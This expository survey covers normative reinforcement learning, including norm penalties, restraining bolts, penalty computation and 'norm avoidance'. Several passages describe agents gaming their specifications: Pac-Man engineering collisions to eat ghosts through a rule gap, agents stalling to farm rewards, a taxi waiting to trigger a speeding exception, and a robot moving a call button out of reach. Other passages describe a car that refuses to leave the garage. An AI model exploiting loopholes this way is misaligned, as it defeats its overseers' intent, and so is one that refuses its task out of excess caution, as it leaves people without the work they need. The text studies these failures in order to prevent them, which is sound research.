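Suppose a taxi has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park. The norm against stopping in the road applies, but the company's adviser attacks it with the argument that the vehicle is a taxi. The police adviser attacks that argument because there is a parking space nearby. No argument attacks the police adviser's, so the exemption for taxis is defeated, the norm stands, and the agent receives −1. The advisers debate the speed limit separately. The company's adviser argues that there is no traffic, and the police adviser replies that cities allow no exceptions. That norm also stands, but the stationary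 taxi complies with it.

When two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties can resolve the conflict. If it doesn't, the norm lapses and the agent receives no penalty. Which actions are penalised can therefore depend on the ranking, which the designer also has to choose.

The advisers judge the state the taxi has reached, not the action before it is carried out. A rule like the one-cell margin in Pac-Man is unnecessary because the agent learns the risk for itself. If an action leads to a violation one time in five, its violation score settles at about −0.2.

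Alcaraz also worries that a strict ordering is too rigid, and offers a variant with a margin of tolerance, δ. Suppose three actions have violation scores of 0, −0.2 and −1 and task values of 10, 15 and 20. The strict agent takes the first. With δ at 0.3, the second action's violation score is close enough to the best one for it to remain eligible, and the agent chooses it for its higher task value. The margin also helps when estimated scores are nearly equal. However, it makes the size of the penalty matter again. If each violation brought −10, the second action would score −2 and fall outside the margin.

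Alcaraz tested both variants on a 10-by-10 grid, where a taxi had to fetch a passenger without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road. Training lasted 2 million steps. In the basic version, violations soon became rare and the final policy earned 77 points out of a possible 79 without violations. In a version with an extra reward for picking up a passenger, the average reward fell as the taxi learned not to pick up the passenger waiting on the road, then recovered once it found another at a parking space. This taxi also learned to wait until evening, when an exception allowed it to speed, an instance of norm avoidance. On a map with a short cut over the pavement, the agent with a tolerance of one violation took the short cut and earned more.

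Both variants used the advisers, and Alcaraz did not compare them with Neufeld's agent or with penalties chosen by hand. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn from penalties decided by debate, but not that debate places them better than a theorem prover does. The advisers also need a source of arguments, and Alcaraz proposes an algorithm that extracts exceptions to a known norm from data on past behaviour.

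### New environments and new norms

The norms are the easiest part to reuse. When Neufeld moved from the small maze to the large one, the duty of benevolence stayed the same, and the only new norm was that eating an orange ghost counts as eating a person. A different game would take more work, because somebody would have to write a new labelling function and decide again who counts as a person, what counts as eating and how close is too close.

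That is still less work than drawing up a new list of punished state-action pairs, and other people can check it more easily. But the rules work only if the labels are right. In Pac-Man and the merchant game, the labels come directly from the game's records. A real taxi would have to recognise parking spaces from camera images. Alcaraz suggests using a classifier or a language model for this, which would take more computing. If the classifier makes a mistake, the theorem prover's conclusion will follow logically from a false description of the situation.

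New norms for an existing environment are quick to write, but the agent has to learn again from scratch whenever the norms change, as Neufeld (2023) notes in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Neufeld suggests running the filter with the new norms while the agent retrains. Alcaraz's agent can respond to some changes without retraining, but only when the norms were part of its training. During that training, it sometimes receives a signal that the speed limit applies regardless of any exception, so an operator can later send the same signal.

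With both penalties and the filter in place, Pac-Man ate only one ghost, through a gap in the rules. If Pac-Man and a ghost reach the power pellet at the same moment, the game makes the ghost scared before deciding who eats whom. The labels describe the state before the move, when the ghost was not yet scared, so the prover detects no violation. In another experiment, Neufeld kept the filter on during both training and play and added no penalties. That agent won 80.5 per cent of its games and ate 0.138 ghosts per game, with no recorded violations. It had learned to cause the collision on purpose. Adding a rule against entering the power pellet's cell reduced the number of ghosts eaten to zero, and the agent won 81.2 per cent of its games. The rule was easy to write, but Neufeld first had to go back over the games to find out how the ghosts were being eaten.

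## The merchant game and hungry Pac-Man: penalties for norms that unfold over time

Neufeld's theorem prover checks each action against the facts that hold at that moment, so it can't enforce a deadline. Suppose merchants must visit the market before sunset. At sunset, two merchants are on the same stretch of road, but only one has been to the market. They are in the same state and take the same action, so a penalty on that state-action pair would punish the merchant who met the deadline as well as the one who missed it.

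The state has to include a record of the past, as with the garden norm about replanting trampled flowers. The designer writes the norm in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and a standard procedure turns the statement into the record the agent needs.

### A deadline as an automaton

The version used here is linear temporal logic over finite traces. A trace is the list of labels that hold at each step of an episode, such as "at home" or "sun down". The logic adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not". "Eventually X" is true if X holds at some step, and "always X" if X holds at every step. "X until Y" is true if Y happens at some step and X holds at every step before it. In this language, a merchant breaks the market norm when the following is true:

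eventually (at home and (not at market until sun down)).

Any such formula can be translated into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads the labels one step at a time and reaches a final state when the formula has come true. The automaton for the market norm needs three states.

| Present state | Labels at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | At home, sun up | Pending |
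| Idle | At home, sun down | Violated |
| Pending | At the market, sun up | Idle |
| Pending | Sun down | Violated |
| Idle or pending | Anything else | No change |

The agent's new state combines its place in the game with the state of the automaton. The two merchants on the road are now in different states, because one's automaton is idle and the other's is pending. The penalty applies when the automaton reaches "violated", so it can again be assigned to a state-action pair, and ordinary Q-learning can handle it.

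The table also shows details that are easy to miss in the formula. A merchant who arrives just as the sun goes down is late. If the automaton restarts after each violation, a merchant who is still at home after dark breaks the norm again at every step.

The record makes the learning problem larger. A norm whose automaton has two states doubles the number of states the agent has to learn about, and five such norms multiply it by 32. In the worst case, the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but most norms that researchers have tried produce small automata.

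### The restraining bolt

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) uses this construction to control an agent from outside. A restraining bolt, named after the Star Wars device that keeps droids obedient, is a set of temporal formulas, each with a reward that the agent receives when the formula is satisfied. The bolt has its own sensors and passes the agent only the rewards and the current states of the automata.

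In one example, a simulated robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can detect where people are sitting but not who they are or what they have already received, so without the bolt it learns only to bring any item to anyone. The bolt tracks each guest's identity, age and items. It rewards the robot for serving everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. With two guests, the robot learned to do this after about a minute of simulation, without access to their ages.

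De Giacomo and colleagues don't guarantee that the agent will satisfy the formulas, even after training, since a formula may be impossible to satisfy. They also don't specify how large the rewards should be, saying only that whoever sets them needs to know the order of magnitude of the agent's own rewards.

### Why rewarding compliance can backfire

Many norms are conditional, and in logic a conditional statement is true whenever its condition is false. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account by two of the researchers who adapted the bolt to norms, gives the example of a car that must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. A car rewarded for complying also earns the reward whenever no pedestrians are around, so it can gain by prolonging the journey. This problem didn't arise in the party example, where training episodes ended once the formula was satisfied.

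Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, proved that sometimes no reward for compliance works. In their example, a merchant starts in an area where bandits attack, and must pass a rock and a tree on the way to the market. It gains 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item it delivers. A norm forbids extracting wood, and the merchant receives r points at every step at which it complies. It has three plausible policies:

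- Obey: take only the ore, and reach the market after ten steps.
- Ignore the norm: take the wood as well, and miss one payment of r.
- Stall: stay with the bandits for 15 steps, collecting r each time, and then lose 50 points for the damage.

With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying the norm beats ignoring it only if r is more than 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.1. Obeying beats stalling only if r is less than about 60.0, so no value of r meets both conditions.

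A reward of r for every compliant step is the same as a bonus of r for every step plus a penalty of r for every violation. The bonus would make no difference if all episodes had the same length, but here the merchant can collect more of it by stalling. Without the bonus, obeying returns about 75 and stalling about −10, whatever the size of the penalty. Any penalty above 103.1 for taking the wood then makes obeying the best policy.

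Neufeld and colleagues made this change in their normative restraining bolt, which uses formulas that describe violations, like the one for the market deadline, and subtracts points when they come true. They also had to move the automaton back after each violation, because "eventually X" stays true forever once X has happened. For a deadline or a rule about a single moment, the automaton returns to its starting state. For a duty to keep something up over a period, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so that each further step of neglect counts as another violation.

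### The merchant's norms

In the full merchant game, described above for the theorem prover, the only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) created the game in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* to test whether a single temporal formula could express a whole set of norms. The formula failed on contrary-to-duty obligations.

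The standard example in the literature is a pair of norms: do not kill, and if you kill, kill gently. A formula requiring both is equivalent to "never kill", so it gives no guidance to someone who will kill anyway. Dropping the first norm permits any gentle killing. In the merchant game, the merchant must avoid danger but unload its goods if attacked. A strict formula for these norms prevented it from leaving home, while a relaxed one let it walk through both dangerous areas on its route, including one it could have avoided.

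The normative restraining bolt avoids this by giving each norm its own formula and penalty, and summing the penalties. Neufeld and colleagues trained a merchant for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms, with numbers they chose by trial and error.

| Norms | Points | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of danger; if attacked there, unload | −5 for being in danger, −120 for not unloading | It unloads in the area it has to cross and avoids the other |
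| Extract no wood, unless carrying none | −100 for extracting wood, +100 if the exception applies | It extracts wood once |
| Reach the market before sunset | −50 for being late | It takes a shorter, less profitable route |

In the first case, a merchant that fights in the unavoidable area loses 125 points and one that unloads loses 5. Under the theorem prover's single fixed penalty, both lost the same amount. Without the restart, the merchant would have been punished for the first area whatever it did afterwards, and would have had no reason to avoid the second. The team also had to force the merchant to keep moving towards the market, because otherwise it could have stayed near home.

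The exception in the second case works only because the reward exactly cancels the penalty. With a reward of 120, the merchant would gain 20 points for using the permission, and with a reward of 80 it would lose 20 for something it is allowed to do. With a theorem prover, the two numbers don't have to be balanced, because the prover derives no violation when an exception applies.

These demonstrations each cover a single route in a game without chance, so they show that suitable penalties exist but not how reliably an agent would comply in a less predictable setting.

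### Computing a penalty for each norm

In 2025 the same team replaced trial and error with a calculation. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, treats each norm as a separate objective. The agent learns one set of Q-values for the task and one for each norm, where each violation counts as −1. The penalties are the weights that combine these sets of Q-values.

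Norms do not conflict if, in every state, some action is best for all of them. A single policy then minimises the violations of every norm, with later violations discounted. If the norms do conflict, the designer ranks them. The best policy minimises violations of the top norm, then, among the policies that do so, minimises violations of the second, and so on, with the task last. The team proves that such a policy always exists.

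To find penalties that produce it, they first run Convex Hull Value Iteration, the algorithm from the Public Civility Game, to list the policies that could be best under some set of penalties. They pick the policy that fits the ranking, then use a linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under constraints, to find the smallest total penalty at which this policy outscores all the others.

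A simplified merchant with three options shows how this works. The rewards are invented, and nothing is discounted.

| Option | Task return | Late for the market | Dangerous areas entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Cautious route | 40 | No | 1 |
| Rich route | 90 | No | 2 |

Suppose meeting the deadline ranks above avoiding danger. Both routes meet the deadline, and the cautious one enters fewer dangerous areas, so it is the right choice. Let D be the penalty for entering a dangerous area and L the penalty for being late. The cautious route beats the rich one if 40 − D > 90 − 2D, so D must exceed 50. It beats staying at home if 40 − D > −L, so L must exceed D − 40, which is more than 10.

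The more important norm therefore gets the smaller penalty. This also happened in the real game, where the calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering danger. As in the garden, a penalty reflects how much the agent would gain by breaking the norm, and the merchant already had a good reason to go to the market.

When two norms conflict, raising a penalty is also no longer a safe choice. If the designer doubles D to 100 and leaves L at 10, the merchant stays at home and breaks the more important norm. By contrast, with a single list of unsafe states, as in the lava problems, any penalty above the threshold leads to the same best policy.

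The computed penalties were 2.9 for the norm about danger and 67.7 for the norm about unloading. The team had earlier chosen 5 and 120, both a little under twice as large. For the ban on extracting wood, the computed penalty was 88.1, compared with 100 before.

Separate Q-values also let the designer change the norms after training. Setting a norm's weight to zero suspends it, and restoring the weight brings it back. In one test, the permission to extract a first piece of wood came into force only after 15 steps. The merchant walked past the first tree, took wood from the second and left the rest alone. After such a change, the designer may have to solve the linear program again but doesn't need to repeat the first stage, which takes more computation. However, a norm that was never part of the training has no Q-values, so it can't be added by changing a weight. The existing Q-values were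 also calculated for an agent that keeps following its old policy, so the adjusted behaviour may not be the best one under the new norms.

The guarantees apply to the best policy for the computed penalties, which the agent still has to find. The calculation also needs a complete model of the environment, although the agent can learn without one. The main obstacle is the first stage, where the list contains, in the worst case, one entry for every way of assigning an action to each state. With 4 actions and 20 states, that is about 10¹² entries, and an automaton that doubles the number of states raises it to about 10²⁴. For the deadline and danger norms on the small merchant map, the calculation took about two and a half hours and used up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

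### The car that never leaves the garage

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) abandon the calculation in larger environments, both because of memory constraints and because they object to strict rankings themselves.

Suppose the highest-ranked norm for a self-driving car is to avoid collisions. Because every trip carries some chance of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, a strict ranking keeps the car in the garage, like the garden agent that waited on the doorstep. If a trip is worth 10 points and one trip in a million ends in a collision, the method from 2025 would compute a penalty of about 10 million points, the amount needed to keep the car parked.

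The objection applies to lower-ranked norms as well as to the task. A strict ranking uses its lower levels only to break ties, and ties are rare in an environment with chance. An agent would therefore violate the second norm any number of times for the smallest improvement on the first.

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in moral theories that put some considerations strictly above others. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that these theories can give satisfactory guidance when outcomes are uncertain, against the criticism that they inevitably lead to unacceptable decisions in such cases.

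There is also a case for strict rankings in reinforcement learning. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, some of which take absolute priority over others. It argues that there is generally no straightforward way to write a single reward for such a task without sometimes giving the agent a reason to put a less important aim first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) accepts strict rankings only for objectives that can't be traded off, and concedes that these may be less common in practice. It suggests using strict rankings to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. The garage objection is weaker there if many policies carry no risk of escape, because the agent can then choose among them by how well they do the task.

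A compromise is to allow some slack, such as accepting any route that takes at most 20 per cent longer than the fastest. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that an earlier method guarantees the right policy only for an amount of slack that is usually too small to express what users want. It also finds that versions of Q-learning with thresholds perform very poorly in most cases, because the values they try to learn depend on the agent's history as well as its present state. These findings are a reason for caution about the thresholds and margins of tolerance that Neufeld and Alcaraz proposed for single norms.

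### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler keep the temporal formulas and the automata but search for the penalties by experiment. Their test is a version of Pac-Man with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. Pac-Man can eat up to four scared ghosts per game, and the highest possible score is 1,795. The norms are:

- Vegan: eat no ghosts.
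- Vegetarian: eat no ghosts, except blue ones.
- Hungry: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- Pause: after eating a ghost, stand still for one turn.

The team combined these into six sets. "Hungry vegan" contains a direct conflict, and the hungry norm has priority, so an ideal player eats exactly one ghost. The pause is a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies only after Pac-Man has broken the vegan norm.

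They used two standard learning algorithms. DQN replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. PPO adjusts the policy directly in small steps, like TRPO, the algorithm from the Safety Gym experiments. Both received 83 facts about the game and the states of the automata. All penalties went into a single reward, because common software for deep learning doesn't support separate objectives. The agent therefore has no separate Q-values for each norm, and the designer can't switch norms off after training.

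For each set of norms, a search program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, using the earlier results to choose the next combination. Each trial trained five policies and tested each one on 1,000 games. The program then scored the trial with a metric:

average score / highest possible score + the sum over all norms of bʷ × (1 − violations / most possible violations).

Here w is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms, and b sets how much each rank counts compared with the one below. If b is very large, the metric amounts to a strict ranking. If b is 1, all norms and the score count equally. The team set b to 10.

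This avoids the memory problem but requires a great deal of training. Training a policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so 100 trials, each training five policies, take about 2,500 core-hours. In the merchant game, the search found different penalties from the earlier calculation because it doesn't minimise them, but the merchant learned the same policy.

### Results by norm set

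After the search, the team trained 20 new policies for each combination of algorithm and set of norms, and tested each policy on 10,000 games. They had tuned the penalties for each set on only one of the two algorithms, marked "tuned" in the table. The table shows average violations per game.

| Norms | Algorithm | Hungry norm broken | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
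| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN, tuned | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN, tuned | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO, tuned | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry vegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
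| Hungry vegan | PPO, tuned | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry vegetarian | DQN, tuned | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry vegetarian | PPO | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry vegan with pause | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry vegan with pause | PPO, tuned | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

(The first two rows count how often an agent trained without penalties would have broken the norms.)

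The vegan norm gives the clearest result. With DQN, the number of ghosts eaten fell from about 3.7 per game to 0.009, and the score fell from 1,490 to 869. Most of that loss is unavoidable, because a player that eats no ghosts can score at most 995. Excluding points for ghosts, the vegan agent scored about 867 against the unrestricted agent's 748, and it won more games.

The search produced a penalty of 1,637 for eating a ghost, although a ghost is worth only 200 points. The penalty is probably this much larger because Pac-Man can also eat ghosts by accident. At a penalty slightly above 200, Pac-Man has no reason to chase a ghost but also little reason to take a detour around one.

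With the vegetarian norms, the PPO agent ate 0.73 permitted blue ghosts per game and the DQN agent ate 1.90. The team suspects that the PPO agent had trouble distinguishing between the ghosts using the facts it received, much as Neufeld's earlier agent did when its features didn't record colour.

The algorithms differed most under the hungry vegan norms. PPO came close to the ideal of one ghost per game and won 82 per cent of its games. DQN won 18 per cent, with an average score of 44. It ate a ghost in at most 9 per cent of games and broke the hungry norm in 41 per cent, so in about half of all games it must have finished without eating a ghost or reaching 100 points.

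This comparison favours PPO, because the team had tuned the penalties with it. Tuning probably doesn't fully explain DQN's worse results, since DQN had also done much worse on these norms in preliminary tests with penalties set by hand. But when the team added the pause, which came with a new set of penalties, DQN won 77 per cent of its games. This suggests the penalties were at least part of the problem, which fits the finding by Booth and colleagues that a reward tuned with one algorithm may not suit another.

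Both algorithms learned the pause almost perfectly. DQN never broke it, and PPO did so about three times in 1,000 games.

The team also trained DQN on images of the game instead of the list of facts. It learned the vegan norm well, eating about one ghost in 1,000 games. It broke the vegetarian norms more often than before, since scared ghosts turn very pale and are hard to tell apart. Training failed on the sets that include both the hungry and vegan norms. The penalty for staying hungry arrives only when the score reaches 100, long after the decisions that led to it, while the penalty for eating a ghost arrives at once. Even in these tests, the labels that drive the automata came from the game itself.

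### What a softer ranking costs

The metric's parameter b sets how many violations of a lesser norm count as much as one violation of a more important one. For the hungry vegetarian norms, the team also tested an alternative pair of penalties. DQN agents trained with these penalties broke the hungry norm 0.08 times per game and ate 0.05 orange ghosts. The PPO agents in the table broke the hungry norm less often, 0.05 times per game, but ate far more orange ghosts, 0.40 per game. The metric ranks the PPO agents higher when b is 10, but the DQN agents higher when b is below about 5.9. Per 100 games, the DQN agents break the hungry norm 3 more times and eat about 35 fewer orange ghosts.

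Most people would probably choose the DQN agents, and the team makes the same point in favour of a low b. In their analysis, raising b only slightly improved results on the hungry norm and led to many more violations of the vegetarian one. But no theorem gives the right value, so the designer has to look at the resulting behaviour and decide.

The search is also imprecise. With the alternative penalties, DQN broke both norms less than half as often as with the pair the search selected, and it scores higher on the metric even when b is 10. Five training runs per trial may be too few to identify the best penalties reliably.

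A value of b that suits one environment can be dangerous in another. Suppose a designer used the same metric for the car in the garage, giving it 1 for reaching the destination, 0 for staying parked or crashing, and a further b for avoiding a collision. A parked car scores b. A car that crashes on a fraction p of its trips scores (1 − p)(1 + b) on average, which is higher when p is below 1/(1 + b). With b at 10, a car that crashes on one trip in twelve scores higher than a parked car. For a parked car to outscore every car that crashes more than once in a million trips, b would have to be about a million.

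## Agents that escape a penalty by keeping the norm from applying

The car in the garage gives up its task to avoid breaking a norm, but sometimes an agent can do its task and still avoid the penalty by arranging things so that the norm doesn't apply. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call this norm avoidance in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*. The agent never violates the norm, but it uses a loophole to get around the norm's purpose.

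Alcaraz develops the idea in the thesis that introduced the taxi and its advisers, and compares it to adopting a dog during a COVID-19 lockdown to be allowed outside. Walking the dog would be acceptable if the owner already had it or wanted one anyway.

### A wheelbarrow on the path

Suppose the garden's norm is to keep off the flower beds unless the path around the garden is blocked. A wheelbarrow stands beside the path, and the agent can tip it across the path in 2 steps. The designer follows the norm exactly, subtracting 3 points for each step onto a flower bed while the path is open.

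| Route | Return without penalties | Return with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 6 | 0 |
| Go around | 2 | 2 |
| Block the path, then cross | 4 | 4 |

Without penalties, the agent crosses. Once the penalty exceeds 1 point per bed, it blocks the path before crossing. A penalty of a million has the same effect, because an agent that blocks the path never receives it. Ranking the norm strictly above the task doesn't help either, because going around and blocking the path both avoid violations, and the task reward breaks the tie in favour of blocking. With the side gate, the designer could solve the problem by moving the penalty to the flower beds, but here the penalty is already on violations of the norm.

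The taxi that waited for evening similarly kept the speeding ban from applying. Its rules allow a late taxi to speed, and any taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late. In that version of the game, the taxi gains 45 points for picking up the passenger and 100 for delivering them. With a passenger on board, it loses 1 point per step at legal speed and 0.5 when speeding. The best return Alcaraz reports is 140.5, which fits a trip of nine fast steps. The same trip at legal speed would return 136.

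In this version, the taxi loses points for time only when it has a passenger, so it can wait without losing any while it is empty. In the basic version, it loses 1 point for every step it waits, so a gain of 4.5 points would justify waiting at most four steps. The norms were the same in both versions, and only the task rewards differed.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) had earlier found a related problem in Pac-Man, in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*. They used a filter to stop Pac-Man from eating ghosts, but once he had eaten one, the norms permitted him to eat any others. In 1,000 games he ate 97 ghosts, 55 of them in violation of the norms, compared with 43 ghosts under a plain ban. They think the points from permitted ghosts taught the agent to get into situations where it had to eat the first one. The rise from 43 to 55 forbidden ghosts could be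 chance, but the other 42 ghosts were permitted only because of an earlier violation.

### Violation, compliance and defeat

In this work, a norm is "defeated" when an exception suspends it. A penalty for violations can't detect avoidance, because an agent violates a norm only while it is in force. Alcaraz therefore uses two signals for each norm n and each move from state s to state s′ by action a:

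- C(s, a, s′, n) is −1 if the move fails to comply with the norm, whether or not an exception applies, and 0 otherwise.
- D(s, a, s′, n) is −1 if the norm is defeated, and 0 otherwise.

The violation signal follows from these:

V = min(0, C − D).

| Move in the garden | C | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk along the open path | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step onto a flower bed, path open | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Step onto a flower bed, path blocked | −1 | −1 | 0 |
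| Stand on the doorstep, path blocked | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The agent that goes around and the agent with the wheelbarrow both have a V of 0 throughout, but only the agent with the wheelbarrow ever has a C of −1.

A move is norm avoidant if the norm is defeated, the move doesn't comply with it, and the agent has no excuse. The definition provides two excuses:

- Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
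- The agent defeated the norm while following a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

As worded, the definition counts a move as avoidance if either excuse is missing. A car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road has the first excuse but not the second, so its move would count as avoidance. But Alcaraz treats this car as behaving correctly, and the definition therefore makes sense only if avoidance means having neither excuse.

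### Who caused the exception

The agent learns separate Q-values for compliance and defeat. Q_D(s, a, n) estimates whether norm n will be defeated if the agent takes action a and then does its best to keep the norm in force. The agent is responsible for the defeat if some other available action x had a better value:

Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n).

In the garden, tipping the wheelbarrow has a value of −1 and walking past it a value of 0, so an agent that tips it is responsible. If a gardener has already blocked the path, every action has a value of −1 and the agent is not responsible. The agent records whether it is responsible, because whether a later step onto the flowers counts against it depends on who blocked the path.

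A further signal, written C†, counts non-compliance only with norms that the agent itself defeated. The simplest of the three remedies, called Lex, ranks actions in this order:

Q_V ≻ Q_C† ≻ Q_R.

The agent first minimises violations, then minimises non-compliance with norms it has defeated, and only then maximises the task reward Q_R. The first stage rules out crossing the garden and the second rules out using the wheelbarrow, so the agent goes around. If the gardener blocked the path, the agent crosses the garden, as the norm allows.

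Alcaraz also had to change how the agent learns these values. Ordinary Q-learning adds up signals over time, so an exception lasting ten steps would count as ten times as bad as one lasting a single step. An agent could then become "responsible" just by taking a longer route. The new rule keeps the worst value along the path instead of the sum. This makes trampling two flower beds no worse than trampling one, but the designer can add up violations where their number or duration matters.

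The test for responsibility has no margin for small differences. If one road has a 1 per cent chance of being blocked and another has a 2 per cent chance, a car that takes the second counts as responsible for the resulting exception, even if it had a good reason to go that way. Because estimated values are rarely exactly equal, small errors could also make an agent count as responsible for something it didn't influence. Alcaraz suggests trying other definitions of responsibility, including ones that fit the law better.

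### Six small test cases

The other two remedies also take the agent's goals into account. Lex-C uses the order

Q_V ≻ Q_C† ≻ Q_G ≻ Q_C ≻ Q_R,

where Q_G estimates how many goals the agent will reach. Among actions that reach equally many goals, the agent prefers to comply even with norms that somebody else defeated. Lex-O uses the same order but forgives an agent for defeating a norm if it was on the best path to one of its goals, and that path involved neither violations nor taking advantage of the defeat.

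Alcaraz compared them with an agent that maximises only the task reward.

| Situation | Behaviour counted as correct | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's only road | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but there is a longer road | Take the longer road | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent may buy extra energy only if it has used less than its optimal amount | Use the optimal amount and don't buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
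| The same, but the agent can share energy with its neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but waiting at a busy stop serves more passengers | Wait, obey the limit, shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third case, the loophole is to use slightly too little energy now, then buy cheap energy and store it until prices rise. In the fifth case, the tram can wait for more passengers and then speed because it is late.

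Each case has only a handful of states, and the outcome of every action is certain. Alcaraz designed the cases around the conditions in the definition, so the results show that Lex-O carries out the definition, but not that it would find loopholes nobody had thought of. The tests did not include the taxi that waited for evening. The reward-only agent is a weak comparison because it ignores norms. A better comparison would be an agent that first minimises violations and then maximises reward. It would probably use the loopholes in the third, fifth and sixth cases.

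Lex-C and Lex-O can also make an exception almost useless. Suppose the gardener has blocked the path, and the only other way around the flower beds takes 20 steps. Crossing the beds returns 6 and the long way returns −10. Both routes reach the goal, so an agent using either remedy takes the long way, although the norm permits crossing. Similarly, a car that may turn right at a red light would always wait for green, unless the designer labelled the turn as compliant.

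This may be right for driving on the pavement, where the exception is a last resort, but it makes little sense for an ordinary permission like the right turn. Alcaraz acknowledges a related difficulty in telling exceptions from prima facie obligations, duties that a stronger consideration can outweigh.

### When avoidance is the right thing to do

Someone who doubts they can keep a promise should not make it. If they don't make it, the duty to keep it never arises, and few people would call this a loophole.

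Neufeld and colleagues tested something similar with a "cautious" Pac-Man that kept away from the power pellets, so the ghosts never became scared and he could not eat them. He won only 13.9 per cent of his games, compared with 90.7 per cent under the plain ban. Pac-Man can win without power pellets, but the team added the restriction as a filter after training, and he sometimes got stuck at the blocked cells. They also cite an earlier proof that preventing a situation is sometimes the only way to comply with the norms.

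Under Alcaraz's definition, an agent avoids a norm only when it defeats the norm, or finds it already defeated, and then fails to comply with it. Neither the careful promiser nor the cautious Pac-Man does what the norm forbids, so neither counts as avoiding it. The definition classifies both examples correctly, but it also excludes some behaviour that most people would object to.

Suppose a care robot must fetch a nurse whenever a patient presses the call button, and the robot moves the button out of reach. The patient can't call, so the duty never arises and C stays at 0. Formally, the robot has done the same as the person who makes no promise. But making fewer promises doesn't make promises less reliable, whereas moving the button defeats its purpose, which is to get patients help. The signals C and D contain no information about a norm's purpose, and all six test cases concern exceptions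 to prohibitions.

The call-button problem also arises in reactive synthesis, where software builds a controller from a logical specification. A typical specification says that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the controller must provide certain guarantees, so the controller can satisfy it by making the assumptions false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) gives an example in which a controller must grant every request at the next step. The specification assumes that the environment never stops making requests and never repeats a request before a grant. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the environment must either stop making requests or repeat one, and either breaks an assumption.

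*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) offers a tool that shows designers where a controller can succeed only by breaking an assumption about its environment. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) aims to build controllers that don't prevent the environment from meeting such assumptions. A similar rule would forbid the care robot from interfering with the patient's ability to call.

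Alcaraz's line also depends on the list of goals. In the energy cases, an agent that uses less energy to buy more is avoiding the norm, but if it uses less because it shares with its neighbours, Lex-O lets it buy. Lex-O also lets an agent buy if it shares only to qualify for the purchase. Alcaraz argues that artificial agents can't have insincere intentions, but this doesn't solve the problem, because Lex-O checks only whether a path was the best way to reach some listed goal, not why the agent chose it. If the designer listed owning a dog as a goal, Lex-O would excuse every lockdown adoption.

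Two agents could also keep each other's norms from applying. If each blocks the other's path, neither has caused the exception it uses to escape a penalty. Alcaraz leaves this problem open.

### What the designer has to specify

To penalise violations, a designer only needs to know whether an action broke a norm that was in force. These remedies require the designer to check separately whether the norm was defeated and whether the action would otherwise have broken it. Alcaraz's advisers already determine whether a norm is defeated. Neufeld's theorem prover reports no violation when an exception applies, so it would probably have to run again without the exceptions.

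For Lex-C and Lex-O, the designer must also label every goal. If the agent can achieve a goal several times, each time needs its own label, so a taxi with three passengers to deliver has three goals. The agent also has more to learn, because Lex involves four sets of Q-values for each norm: violations, compliance, defeat and C†. With three norms and the task, the taxi agent has 13 sets, compared with two for the original taxi agent. The agent can learn the values for C† only after it has learned those for compliance and defeat.

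Like other strict orderings, these don't require the designer to decide how large a penalty should be, but they can lead to long detours when outcomes depend on chance. Alcaraz again suggests a margin of tolerance for designers who would accept some risk.

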